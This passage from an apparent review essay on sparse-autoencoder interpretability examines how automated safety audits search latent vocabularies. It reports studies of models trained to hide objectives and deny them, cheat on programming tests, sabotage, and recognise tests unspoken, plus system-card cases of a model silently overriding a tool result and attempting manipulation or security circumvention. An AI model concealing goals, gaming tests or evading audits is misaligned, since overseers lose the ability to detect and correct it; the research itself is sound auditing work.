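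Neuronpedia has also changed units before. It began with a game in which people explained neurons, but dropped it in early 2024 to support researchers, at first mainly those working on SAEs. By 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* was announcing 36,000 attention heads from 37 models and 8.6 million neurons from nine. The site also hosts natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns an activation into text and another turns the text back into an activation. This method needs no fixed list of latents, so it could replace the old units, though Lin and Chanin warn that the text can be made up. It is also a cheap way to label SAE latents, and it sometimes wrote passable labels when they tried it.

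Other groups are trying a range of methods. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026) covers the interpretability company Goodfire's shift from SAEs to the geometry of representations. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to explain neurons. *ICA Lens* finds directions with a classical statistical method, without a large dictionary. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, but the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos also used probes and a model that puts activations into words.

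Sharing has also helped to expose bad units. Outsiders found several of the artifacts described earlier because they could download the dictionaries, and Chen used results stored by Neuronpedia to find the shortcut in fuzzing scores. A laboratory that kept its dictionaries private would have to find such problems itself. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind addressed some known problems by using nested dictionaries to counter absorption and adding a penalty that let it eliminate latents active on more than 10% of tokens. These changes produce better latents but leave open whether latents are the right kind of unit.

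### Agents and the cost of switching

Agents lower the cost of each step in a switch but may greatly increase the number of steps. Let $T$ be the cost of training and labelling a new dictionary, $N$ the number of findings that rest on the old one, and $c$ the cost of redoing each finding. Then

$$\text{cost of switching} = T + N c$$

If $T = 100$, $c = 1$ and $N = 50$ in arbitrary units, a switch takes $100 + 50 = 150$ units. If agents cut $T$ and $c$ to a tenth but produce 5,000 findings, the total rises to $10 + 500 = 510$. With 500 findings, it falls to $10 + 50 = 60$. In this example, agents reduce the total as long as they multiply the number of findings by less than 28.

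There are signs that $T$ is falling. One developer's *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has dictionaries for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. But each was trained on only 110 million tokens of code, and in GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, latents kept becoming more repeatable until about 10 billion tokens. Chanin has also had Claude improve SAEs on its own, using SynthSAEBench, a test with 16,000 synthetic features. The test supplies the list of features to recover, so success on it leads to better dictionaries, not other kinds of unit.

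Newer software makes alternatives to dictionary features easier to try. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents an open engine that lets a researcher or agent read and change activations at 34 standard points in a network, whatever the architecture. An agent can use the engine without a dictionary, and can try the same alternative on many models without writing new code for each.

The $N$ findings are harder to deal with. Agents often can't translate them directly into the new dictionary, because many old latents will have no close match in it. Paulo and Belrose saw this even between dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. But a team doesn't need to redo all 5,000 findings at once. It could start with those that support a safety decision or that many later papers cite, which would take much less work than the formula predicts.

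This works only if researchers record which units each finding depends on. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, identifies each latent it labels by model, dictionary and index number. It uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check and treats its own labels as aids to the reader. After a switch to new units, an agent could look up such a latent, compare it with the new units and repeat the test. The agent couldn't do this if a paper mentioned only "the deception feature", because it couldn't tell which latent had been tested.

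## What automated safety audits miss when they search a fixed vocabulary

Developers audit models before release for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users, pursuing a hidden goal, or behaving well only when they recognise a test. An agent can do part of this work with the labelled latents of a sparse dictionary. It runs prompts through the model, records which latents are active, and searches their labels for terms such as "deception", "concealment" or "evaluation". Then it reads the passages where the matching latents were active, questions the model and writes a report. The labelled latents are the agent's feature vocabulary, the fixed list of units it can search and refer to.

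People can investigate an alarm that the audit raises. How much they should be reassured when it finds nothing depends on how often it would have caught a real problem.

### Six ways to miss the same mechanism

A model might write secure code for everyone except one company, whose programs it leaves open to attack. The dictionary may have no latent for this sabotage. It may have one latent for the company's name and another for insecure code, but both are also active on plenty of harmless text.

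Even if the dictionary has a latent for deliberately weakened code, that latent may not activate on every example. Because of absorption, a narrower latent for payment software could activate in its place when the weakened code is payment software. An audit that tested the model on payment software would then find the weakened-code latent inactive, even if the model had weakened the code.

A latent without gaps may still have the wrong label. If the labeller was given mostly textbook examples, it might have labelled the latent "code from security tutorials", and a search for sabotage won't return it.

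Even if the latent has a good label, the agent may never find it. Perhaps none of the agent's prompts mentions the company, or its tool displays only the 50 most active latents and this one ranks sixtieth. If the agent does find it, a judging model may dismiss it, since any coding assistant has to represent insecure code.

Finally, the sabotage may be spread over many latents that look harmless individually. Suppose the network represents it as a direction of length 1, and the dictionary reconstructs this from 25 latents with perpendicular directions, each active at 0.2. The reconstruction is perfect, since $25 \times 0.2^2 = 1$. But an agent that ignores activations below 0.5 would miss all 25, and their labels might be about variable names and punctuation. A classifier that measured the whole direction would get the full signal.

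### What a clean result is worth

These failures add up. Suppose that for 80% of harmful mechanisms, the dictionary has a latent that represents the mechanism, so a mechanism spread over many latents counts as a failure here. In 70% of those cases the latent has no relevant gaps and a correct label. The search then finds 90% of what remains, and the judge takes 90% of those findings seriously. The audit detects

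$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.45$$

or 45% of harmful mechanisms, although no stage does worse than 70%.

Now suppose that 10% of the models under audit have such a mechanism, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of the models without one. After a clean result, the probability that a model is harmful is

$$\frac{0.1 \times (1-0.45)}{0.1 \times (1-0.45) + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.06$$

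| Detection rate | Probability of harm after a clean audit | Probability of harm after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6% | 50% |
| 56% | 4.9% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

If an audit has a detection rate of 45%, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem only from 10% to 6%, while an alarm raises it to 50%. A clean result is strong evidence only when the detection rate is very high. The inputs to this calculation are invented, and nobody has measured the rates for a real audit of this kind.

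Running the same audit again adds little. A second run gives the search and the judge another chance, but a missing latent is still missing and a wrong label is still wrong. If the search and the judge fail independently each time, the detection rate after $k$ runs is

$$0.56 \times \left(1 - 0.19^k\right)$$

where 0.56 is the share of mechanisms with a sound, correctly labelled latent, and 0.19 is the chance that the search or the judge then fails. Two runs detect 54% and five runs detect 56%. Someone who treated the five runs as fully independent would calculate 95%. After five clean runs, the probability of harm is still 5% to 6%, depending on whether false alarms recur from run to run. One clean run plus a single clean audit by another method, with the same 45% detection rate but independent failures, would bring it down to about 3.5%.

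### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether latents capture a concept that matters for safety. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's activations, to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation vector, with sparse probes, which can use only one latent or a few.

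The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, and others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting the words. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that the probes had not seen. The team expected sparse probes to do well on this test because a few good latents should capture the concept rather than accidental patterns in the training data.

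On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe had an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) above 0.999. Probes with a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed about half of the gap. Adding the probes' own training prompts to that data made no significant difference, so the problem wasn't simply that the dictionaries' training data had too few harmful requests.

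The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. This lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that the probe puts one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, up from one in 1,000. A developer who tested the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would have seen almost no loss.

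Smith and colleagues could not tell which of three explanations was right: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, the latents may represent those concepts badly, or some of the necessary directions may be missing. They also mention that Apollo Research found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAE probes sometimes outperformed other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

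In an online exchange about these experiments, Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that even if an SAE broke activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might still not generalise much better than ordinary ones. This is a good objection to using sparse probes to test whether the dictionary is complete. It is a weaker objection to the reconstruction result, because the probes in that experiment could use every direction and still did worse.

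The experiment shows that the dictionary represented a known danger poorly, but it doesn't give auditors another way to discover unknown ones. The linear probe learned from thousands of labelled examples of what to look for, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such examples.

### A planted objective

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game directly tested whether people could discover a model's hidden objective. One group trained the model to have the objective, and other groups tried to find it without being told what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded.

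The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how its trainers planted the objective. The training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. An auditor wins by identifying the common cause of the model's strange habits, not just listing them. The cause is that the model has learned about these biases and exploits them.

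Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another loop combined their findings. Repetition helped because agents that fixate on different ideas can make up for each other's failed searches. If four agents each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Anthropic ran many agents and did no better than that, so the agents probably shared some failures, or the loop sometimes discarded the right answer. Anthropic also used this task while developing the agent, so it may score lower on new cases.

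Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents in the 2025 work succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. Repeating the audit could not have fixed the second SAE's dictionary. The difference between the two suggests that an SAE may work partly as a complicated way of searching the training data, and that it may lack latents for concepts that are rare or that a model pieces together from many documents. This is direct evidence for the worry about rare concepts, but it comes from only one model and one concept.

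In 2026 the same team trained a new SAE on generic text and gave it to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents' reports cited latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The SAE's vocabulary let them describe symptoms of the hidden objective but had no latent for the cause. The SAE did not reliably improve the agents' success rate, whether or not they could also search the model's training data.

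Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text, did better, and some found the objective without any training data. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained traces of the invented documents. The results also depended on the layer, as descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer included individual biases but not reward models.

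Agents that could search all of the training data did worse than agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented study. This happened because the agents with full access wrongly expected misalignment to come from the later training stages and mostly searched those.

### AuditBench and the gap between evidence and findings

*AuditBench* extends the game from one model to 56. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour through either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of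 its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

The SAE tool gave the agent a narrow view of the model. It ran 50 generic prompts and collected the 50 most active latents for each token, using public dictionaries for the ordinary Llama model. A language model then removed latents about low-level patterns and discarded any token whose latents did not share a theme. These filters made the output manageable but could also have removed a mechanism spread over latents with unrelated labels. The agent could not use the tool to test a suspicion, because it could not run the SAE on a prompt of its own.

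With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The SAE added little for any type of model. In the best tools, another language model wrote many varied inputs, such as the beginnings of documents for the audited model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58% without using any information about the audited model's internals.

The SAE helped a lot in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific laws. On a model that had learned this from documents, the chat agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with SAE latents found it in 8. The latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But two of the tools that used varied inputs found it in 15 of 16 runs, and a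 model trained to answer questions about activations found it in 14.

In another case, the audit failed even though the vocabulary contained a relevant latent. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents saw these and asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but the labels only indicated the subject. The agents still had to form the hypothesis that the model was cheating on tests, and they did not check for this.

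A tool can provide relevant evidence without helping the agent succeed, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Agents also neglected useful tools or followed misleading evidence from noisy ones. For instance, when a tool pushed the audited models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

A stronger agent might well close some of this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model for its time. The benchmark may also make interpretability tools look better than they are, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are easy to find, while a goal that developed gradually over ordinary training might not. But all the SAE results depend on one set of dictionaries and one way of presenting the latents, so they are weak evidence about what a better tool could do.

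### Latents in audits of released models

Developers now use latents to evaluate models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on capabilities and safety that the company published with the model, describes evaluations that included tools from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time".

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, it had to use a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. An attribution graph showed that latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and that these outweighed the latents for the calculator's answer. The latents helped explain a behaviour that researchers had already noticed, which is easier than finding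 an unknown one.

The natural language autoencoder also mentioned deception on this prompt, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had detected the discrepancy, since nothing earlier suggested a plan to deceive. Their reading is plausible, and the graph supports it. But many audits will depend on similar judgements, and a reviewer with less evidence could use the same reasoning to dismiss a real warning.

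*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts on which selected latents reached the top 1% of their activations. The system found episodes of manipulation and attempts to get around security. In one, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This kind of monitoring can scan far more text than people can read, but it relies on latents that exist and that someone has chosen to monitor. A low number of flags therefore gives little information about mechanisms outside the list.

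Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work on these audits, acknowledge that SAE features can have "unpredictable coverage gaps". They recommend checking the autoencoder's output by other methods because it contains made-up details.

A search can also fail when it uses free text instead of a fixed vocabulary. The same team looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and counted the response as showing awareness if any translation mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said it was being tested. However, on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the relevant passage was short and the random tokens mostly missed it. If the evidence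 occupies 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will all miss it about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$).

The awareness scores moved in the expected direction when the team made the tests more realistic. The scores are useful for comparing two versions of a test, but they can't establish that a model is unaware it is being tested.

### Using latents as leads

Auditors can use active latents to find questions nobody had thought to ask, instead of treating inactive latents as proof of safety. They can then answer those questions by talking to the model or searching its training data, so a poor label or an artifact wastes some time but doesn't become part of the conclusion. The AI regulation case worked this way, and Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their own data the same way. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because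 only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too.

Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind experiments, said in the exchange with Marks that most of the good uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He thought more would come from overseeing a model's reasoning where no one can collect data that isolates the fault. For example, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its user believes may give the same answers on all available data. Marks also thought that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague, approximate version should already be useful.

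Both views fit the poor results on completeness and support using latents alongside other methods. But neither shows that latents are worth the effort as a source of leads. Several simpler tools in *AuditBench* found more, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods could detect flawed datasets about as well as SAEs.

Anthropic tested such a combination in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that catches 70% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about a third of the time, and two harmless models are too few to tell us much about false alarms. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide what they were doing, and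 Treutlein and colleagues limit their claim to overt sabotage.

Concealment could make several methods fail together. The hardest models to audit in *AuditBench* learned their behaviour from example conversations and then went through the stricter training against confessing it. On these models, no tool improved the agent's results over ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made them worse. The 3.5% calculated earlier depends on the two methods failing independently. If the same concealment defeats both, the second clean result adds much less evidence, even when the methods share no vocabulary.

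## Checks that do not assume features exist

If an audit relies on a dictionary, a fault in the dictionary can make both its alarms and its clean results unreliable. Testing such an audit requires evidence that would differ if the dictionary's units were wrong. Researchers can use at least seven kinds of check. All of them make assumptions, but most do not require the latents to match the network's features.

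### Random directions and known answers

A dictionary's score means little without the score of a dictionary whose units were not learned for comparison. The experiments on random transformers removed what the network had learned, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained network and restricted what the dictionary could learn.

They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted kinds on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one kind, the decoder's directions stayed frozen at random values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixes what activates each latent before training begins. The results for one type of SAE at a middle layer of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, were:

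| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes predict properties of a text, such as its language, from either one latent or five. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing changes some latents on the word "Paris" to the values they have on "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

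The paper concludes that the restricted SAEs match the trained one. But its headline figures take the best restricted SAE for each test, and no single restricted SAE matches the trained one on every test. On the editing test, a method that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail every edit but preserve everything else. The frozen directions, at 0.55, are barely better than that, while the trained SAE is clearly better. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored close to 0.5, so the test could hardly distinguish them from the restricted ones.

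The SAE whose directions stayed near their random start matched the trained one at editing, but the restriction was loose enough that this SAE could still learn a good deal about the network's features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68, so the paper's criticism of the test still partly holds.

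Label scores are the worst at distinguishing the trained SAE from the one with nearly random directions. They averaged 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the other, so a good label score does not establish that a unit is a real feature.

Trained dictionaries did better than restricted versions on other measures. Across two types of SAE, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Shi and colleagues describe a harder test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, in which researchers edit only a few latents to try to reproduce the effect of swapping in a whole activation from another prompt. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

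Synthetic data allow a more direct test, because the researcher chooses the true features. *Sanity Checks* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the easier version was solvable. TopK had no such advantage over its restricted versions on real activations.

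A poor dictionary can still contain useful structure. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used SAE directions as the starting point for a slower dictionary-learning algorithm. With a TopK SAE, the match with the true features began at 0.87, compared with 0.30 for random directions. It reached 0.94 within five rounds, instead of about 50 from a random start.

Researchers can also use known features to test whether a benchmark gives better SAEs higher scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built an "oracle" from 4,096 true directions and their exact activations, then scored it alongside 35 trained SAEs. One benchmark trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the relevant latents are switched off. This benchmark ranked the oracle below 11 of the trained SAEs, and at some settings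 its scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Probing scores tracked SAE quality fairly well but did not distinguish between high-scoring SAEs. Almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A test is uninformative if random directions pass it and misleading if the correct answer fails it. Neither result proves that a particular dictionary is wrong, because a bad test can also miss good units. Testing whether a training method recovers known features from synthetic data can show that the method does not find features reliably, but this test assumes that features are directions.

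### Predicting the original network

A second check tests what a claim predicts. The researcher writes down what the original network should do on new inputs, or after a change to its own activations or weights, and then runs the experiment. The prediction is about the network's output, so it can fail even if every latent has a convincing label.

Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and others derived directions from the network's sensitivity. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network more likely to produce that word, now or later. They then split a concept's activation pattern into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part contained only about 6 to 7% of the variance, but when they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among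 the five most likely outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5% of trials.

An extreme case found by Braun and others, and also reported by Shi and colleagues, counts against judging units mainly by how much variance they explain. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output used two.

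A failed prediction can refute a claim about a unit's role in the computation, and sometimes a claim that the unit is complete. In Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 latents accounted for most of the network's behaviour when matching verbs to subjects. But those circuits included error nodes, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the network, so the labelled latents were only part of the explanation.

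The check still assumes that the researcher intervened in the right place and that the altered network behaves as it normally would. It also needs a rule for translating the claim into a change in the activations, and the result can depend too much on that rule.

### When the mapping does the work

A common causal test compares a network with a proposed algorithm. In each of them, the researcher copies the value of an intermediate step from a run on one input into a run on another, then checks whether the network and the algorithm still give the same output. This requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear mappings, in which each variable occupies its own set of directions.

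Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed this limit. They proved that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any algorithm to any network under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
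4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

For example, in a simplified case, a network stores an arbitrary serial number for each prompt, while the algorithm it is compared with first works out the order of the names. A flexible mapping between the two can contain a table that lists the order of the names for each serial number. After a swap, the mapping can return whichever serial number makes the network print the answer the algorithm requires. Every prediction is then correct, even though the network never worked out the order of the names.

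The theorem only proves that such a mapping exists, and the mapping might be impossible to learn or fail on new inputs. But the team also trained mappings and tested them on held-out examples of the IOI task. With flexible mappings, Pythia models with random starting weights matched the algorithm perfectly, so a network that has learned nothing can get a perfect score on this test. With linear mappings, the largest model came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained.

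Restricting the test to linear mappings makes it informative again, but it also brings back the assumption that networks store information linearly. That may be reasonable for language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though examples exist in small recurrent networks. However, most researchers search with linear methods, which weakens this evidence.

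An agent that can choose among 131,072 latents, combine them into groups and adjust their strengths may find an intervention that works more because the search was broad than because of the unit it selected. Switching off one latent chosen in advance carries little of this risk. To control for it, the agent should run the same search on a random network and count only the improvement over that result.

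### Networks with known contents

Another check uses networks whose contents or mechanisms researchers know in advance. A network trained on chess transcripts, for example, has to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, and the rules determine what is on every square.

Shi and colleagues describe how Karvonen and others tested SAEs on such a network. One score measured how well individual latents identified properties of the board, and another measured how well a set of latents could reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 and 0.85. SAEs trained on a random network scored only 0.11 and 0.01, so this test distinguished a trained network from a random one, which label scores had failed to do. Linear probes trained on the known answers scored 0.98 on both, so the network contained information about the board that the latents represented badly.

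The test needed its own controls. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, reconstruction still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. When the researchers excluded those squares, the score dropped to 0.01.

Developers can use chess to check what a network represents, but not how it calculates its next move. To check how a network calculates, they can compile a short program into its weights or train it until it follows a known procedure. Examples include the small transformers that Khan and colleagues gave to agents and the XOR network that exposed the false route in cross-layer transcoders.

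A planted mechanism tests a method's choice of units only if the mechanism doesn't already suit the method. A hard test would use a mechanism that spreads one step over several layers or stores a variable as a curve. Some methods that split up a network's weights have recovered planted mechanisms in toy networks, including ones with features in superposition or representations spread over several layers. But one later version relied on the researchers knowing which pieces belonged together, and an agent studying a natural network would have to work that out itself.

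A method that fails to find a planted mechanism does not reliably find mechanisms of that kind. A successful test applies to a language model only if the model's mechanisms resemble the planted ones.

### AxBench and its reply

Comparing a method with simple baselines tests whether it is worth using. *AxBench* (2025) made this comparison for methods that steer a model's answers towards a chosen concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction, and being fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the whole score zero. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and prompting the model to include the concept worked best.

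Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs because it used latents with Neuronpedia's automatic labels and set one steering strength for all of them. They matched latents of Gemma 2 9B to tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A good match had to be active on most posts with the tag and on few others. They then discarded latents with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each.

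The SAEs now performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. That matters for a fair scientific comparison, but a user who only wants the concept in the answer can still write a prompt.

The improvement suggests some of the earlier failure came from bad labels, poor selection or the wrong strength. If a latent steers well under a new label, the old label was at fault. But the method keeps the concepts that suit the available latents, so a user who needs a particular concept may find no good latent for it. The method also changed the labels, selection and strengths together, so the overall result can't show how much each contributed.

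Comparison with a baseline can show that an SAE is not the best tool for a job. It is weaker evidence about whether a latent is a real unit, because a network may use a unit that is hard to steer with. The comparison is also useful only if the score measures something people want.

### Counting the whole description

A long enough list of units and exceptions can describe anything. The description-length check makes the researcher count everything needed to reproduce the data or behaviour:

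$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{units}} + L_{\text{use of the units}} + L_{\text{remaining error}}$$

Each term is a number of bits. A decomposition is better if it shortens the total, even if it makes one term longer.

Suppose all nine combinations of the three colours and three shapes in the earlier example are equally common, and every strength is 1. With six latents, recording an object means naming one colour and one shape, which takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3 \approx 3.17$ bits. With nine latents for the combinations, it takes the same number of bits, $\log_2 9$, but nine directions take more space to store than six. The total description length is therefore shorter for the dictionary with separate colours and shapes, while the usual sparsity penalty is lower for the one with combinations. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the two dictionaries would have 200 and 10,000 directions, respectively.

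The answer depends on the code, however. Suppose the code doesn't use the fact that there is always one colour and one shape, and just records which two of the six latents are active. There are 15 possible pairs, so each object takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits, or 0.74 more than before. If each direction takes 8,000 bits to store, the nine-latent dictionary needs 24,000 extra bits for its three extra directions, but under this cruder code it still gives the shorter total once there are more than about 33,000 objects.

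Counting bits also limits flexible mappings, because a table with an entry for every prompt is about as long as the behaviour it explains. Sutter and colleagues list description length among several answers to an older form of the problem, in which a powerful probe could memorise information instead of finding it in the network. They say researchers never settled that debate.

One recent result is encouraging, though it doesn't measure bits. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, that splits a network's weights into many simple pieces. In a language model with 67 million parameters, about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces stayed in use whether the researchers allowed half or four times as many pieces as in their main run. The transcoders in the same study used more latents whenever they were allowed more. A stable count suggests less arbitrary splitting. But an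 intensive search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output, so the short account was incomplete.

### Agreement between different units

A finding is more credible if methods that divide the network into different units lead to the same prediction about it. A researcher might use a transcoder and a decomposition of the weights to separately predict what will happen if the network can no longer use a certain word in the prompt, and then run the experiment. Comparing predictions does not require matching the transcoder's latents to pieces of the weights.

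Disagreement between methods can show that a conclusion depends on the method, as it did when two kinds of transcoder gave different accounts of the MIT licence, but it doesn't show which method is wrong. Both may be right about different things. For example, Gurnee and others found that only a small fraction of SAE directions lined up with the directions they had calculated from the network's sensitivity, but most of the remaining latents represented syntax and similar low-level properties, which a network also needs.

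Agreement between methods is useful to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two SAEs share the assumption that features are directions. A decomposition of the weights avoids some of the problems of SAEs, but it usually assumes that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights, an assumption that Olah and others have questioned.

Chanin found that different benchmark scores gave moderately similar rankings of four very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the correlation was only 0.08 for four variants of one design. An agent that tunes an SAE in small steps could therefore improve one score without improving the dictionary.

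### Agents that audit other agents

An auditing agent can check whether another agent did what it reported. Tan describes a research agent whose "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list of components. An auditor that reads the code can show that the claimed evidence does not exist.

This check covers how the research was carried out, so a flawless experiment on a bad latent would probably pass. Tan adds that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the auditing agents. One way to start would be to plant errors in finished projects and count how many the auditor finds.

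An auditor allowed to change the experiment could also test the units by repeating the analysis with random directions, a dictionary trained from another seed, or a method that doesn't use latents. If the conclusion stays the same with random directions, the original experiment gave no evidence for the latent.

### Testing "this latent detects deception"

Suppose an agent reports that a latent detects deception because it is active on 90% of a model's lies and 5% of its honest answers. If that label fails a test, the failure is evidence against the label when another description of the same latent would pass, and evidence against treating the latent as a unit when no reasonable description would pass but a different way of dividing the network does better.

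| Check | Against the label | Against the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | An unrelated label predicts the latent's activity as well | The best of equally many random directions separates lies as well, so the evidence for the unit disappears |
| New inputs and interventions | The latent is active on honest reports about fraud | Lies depend on a direction that the latent only partly captures |
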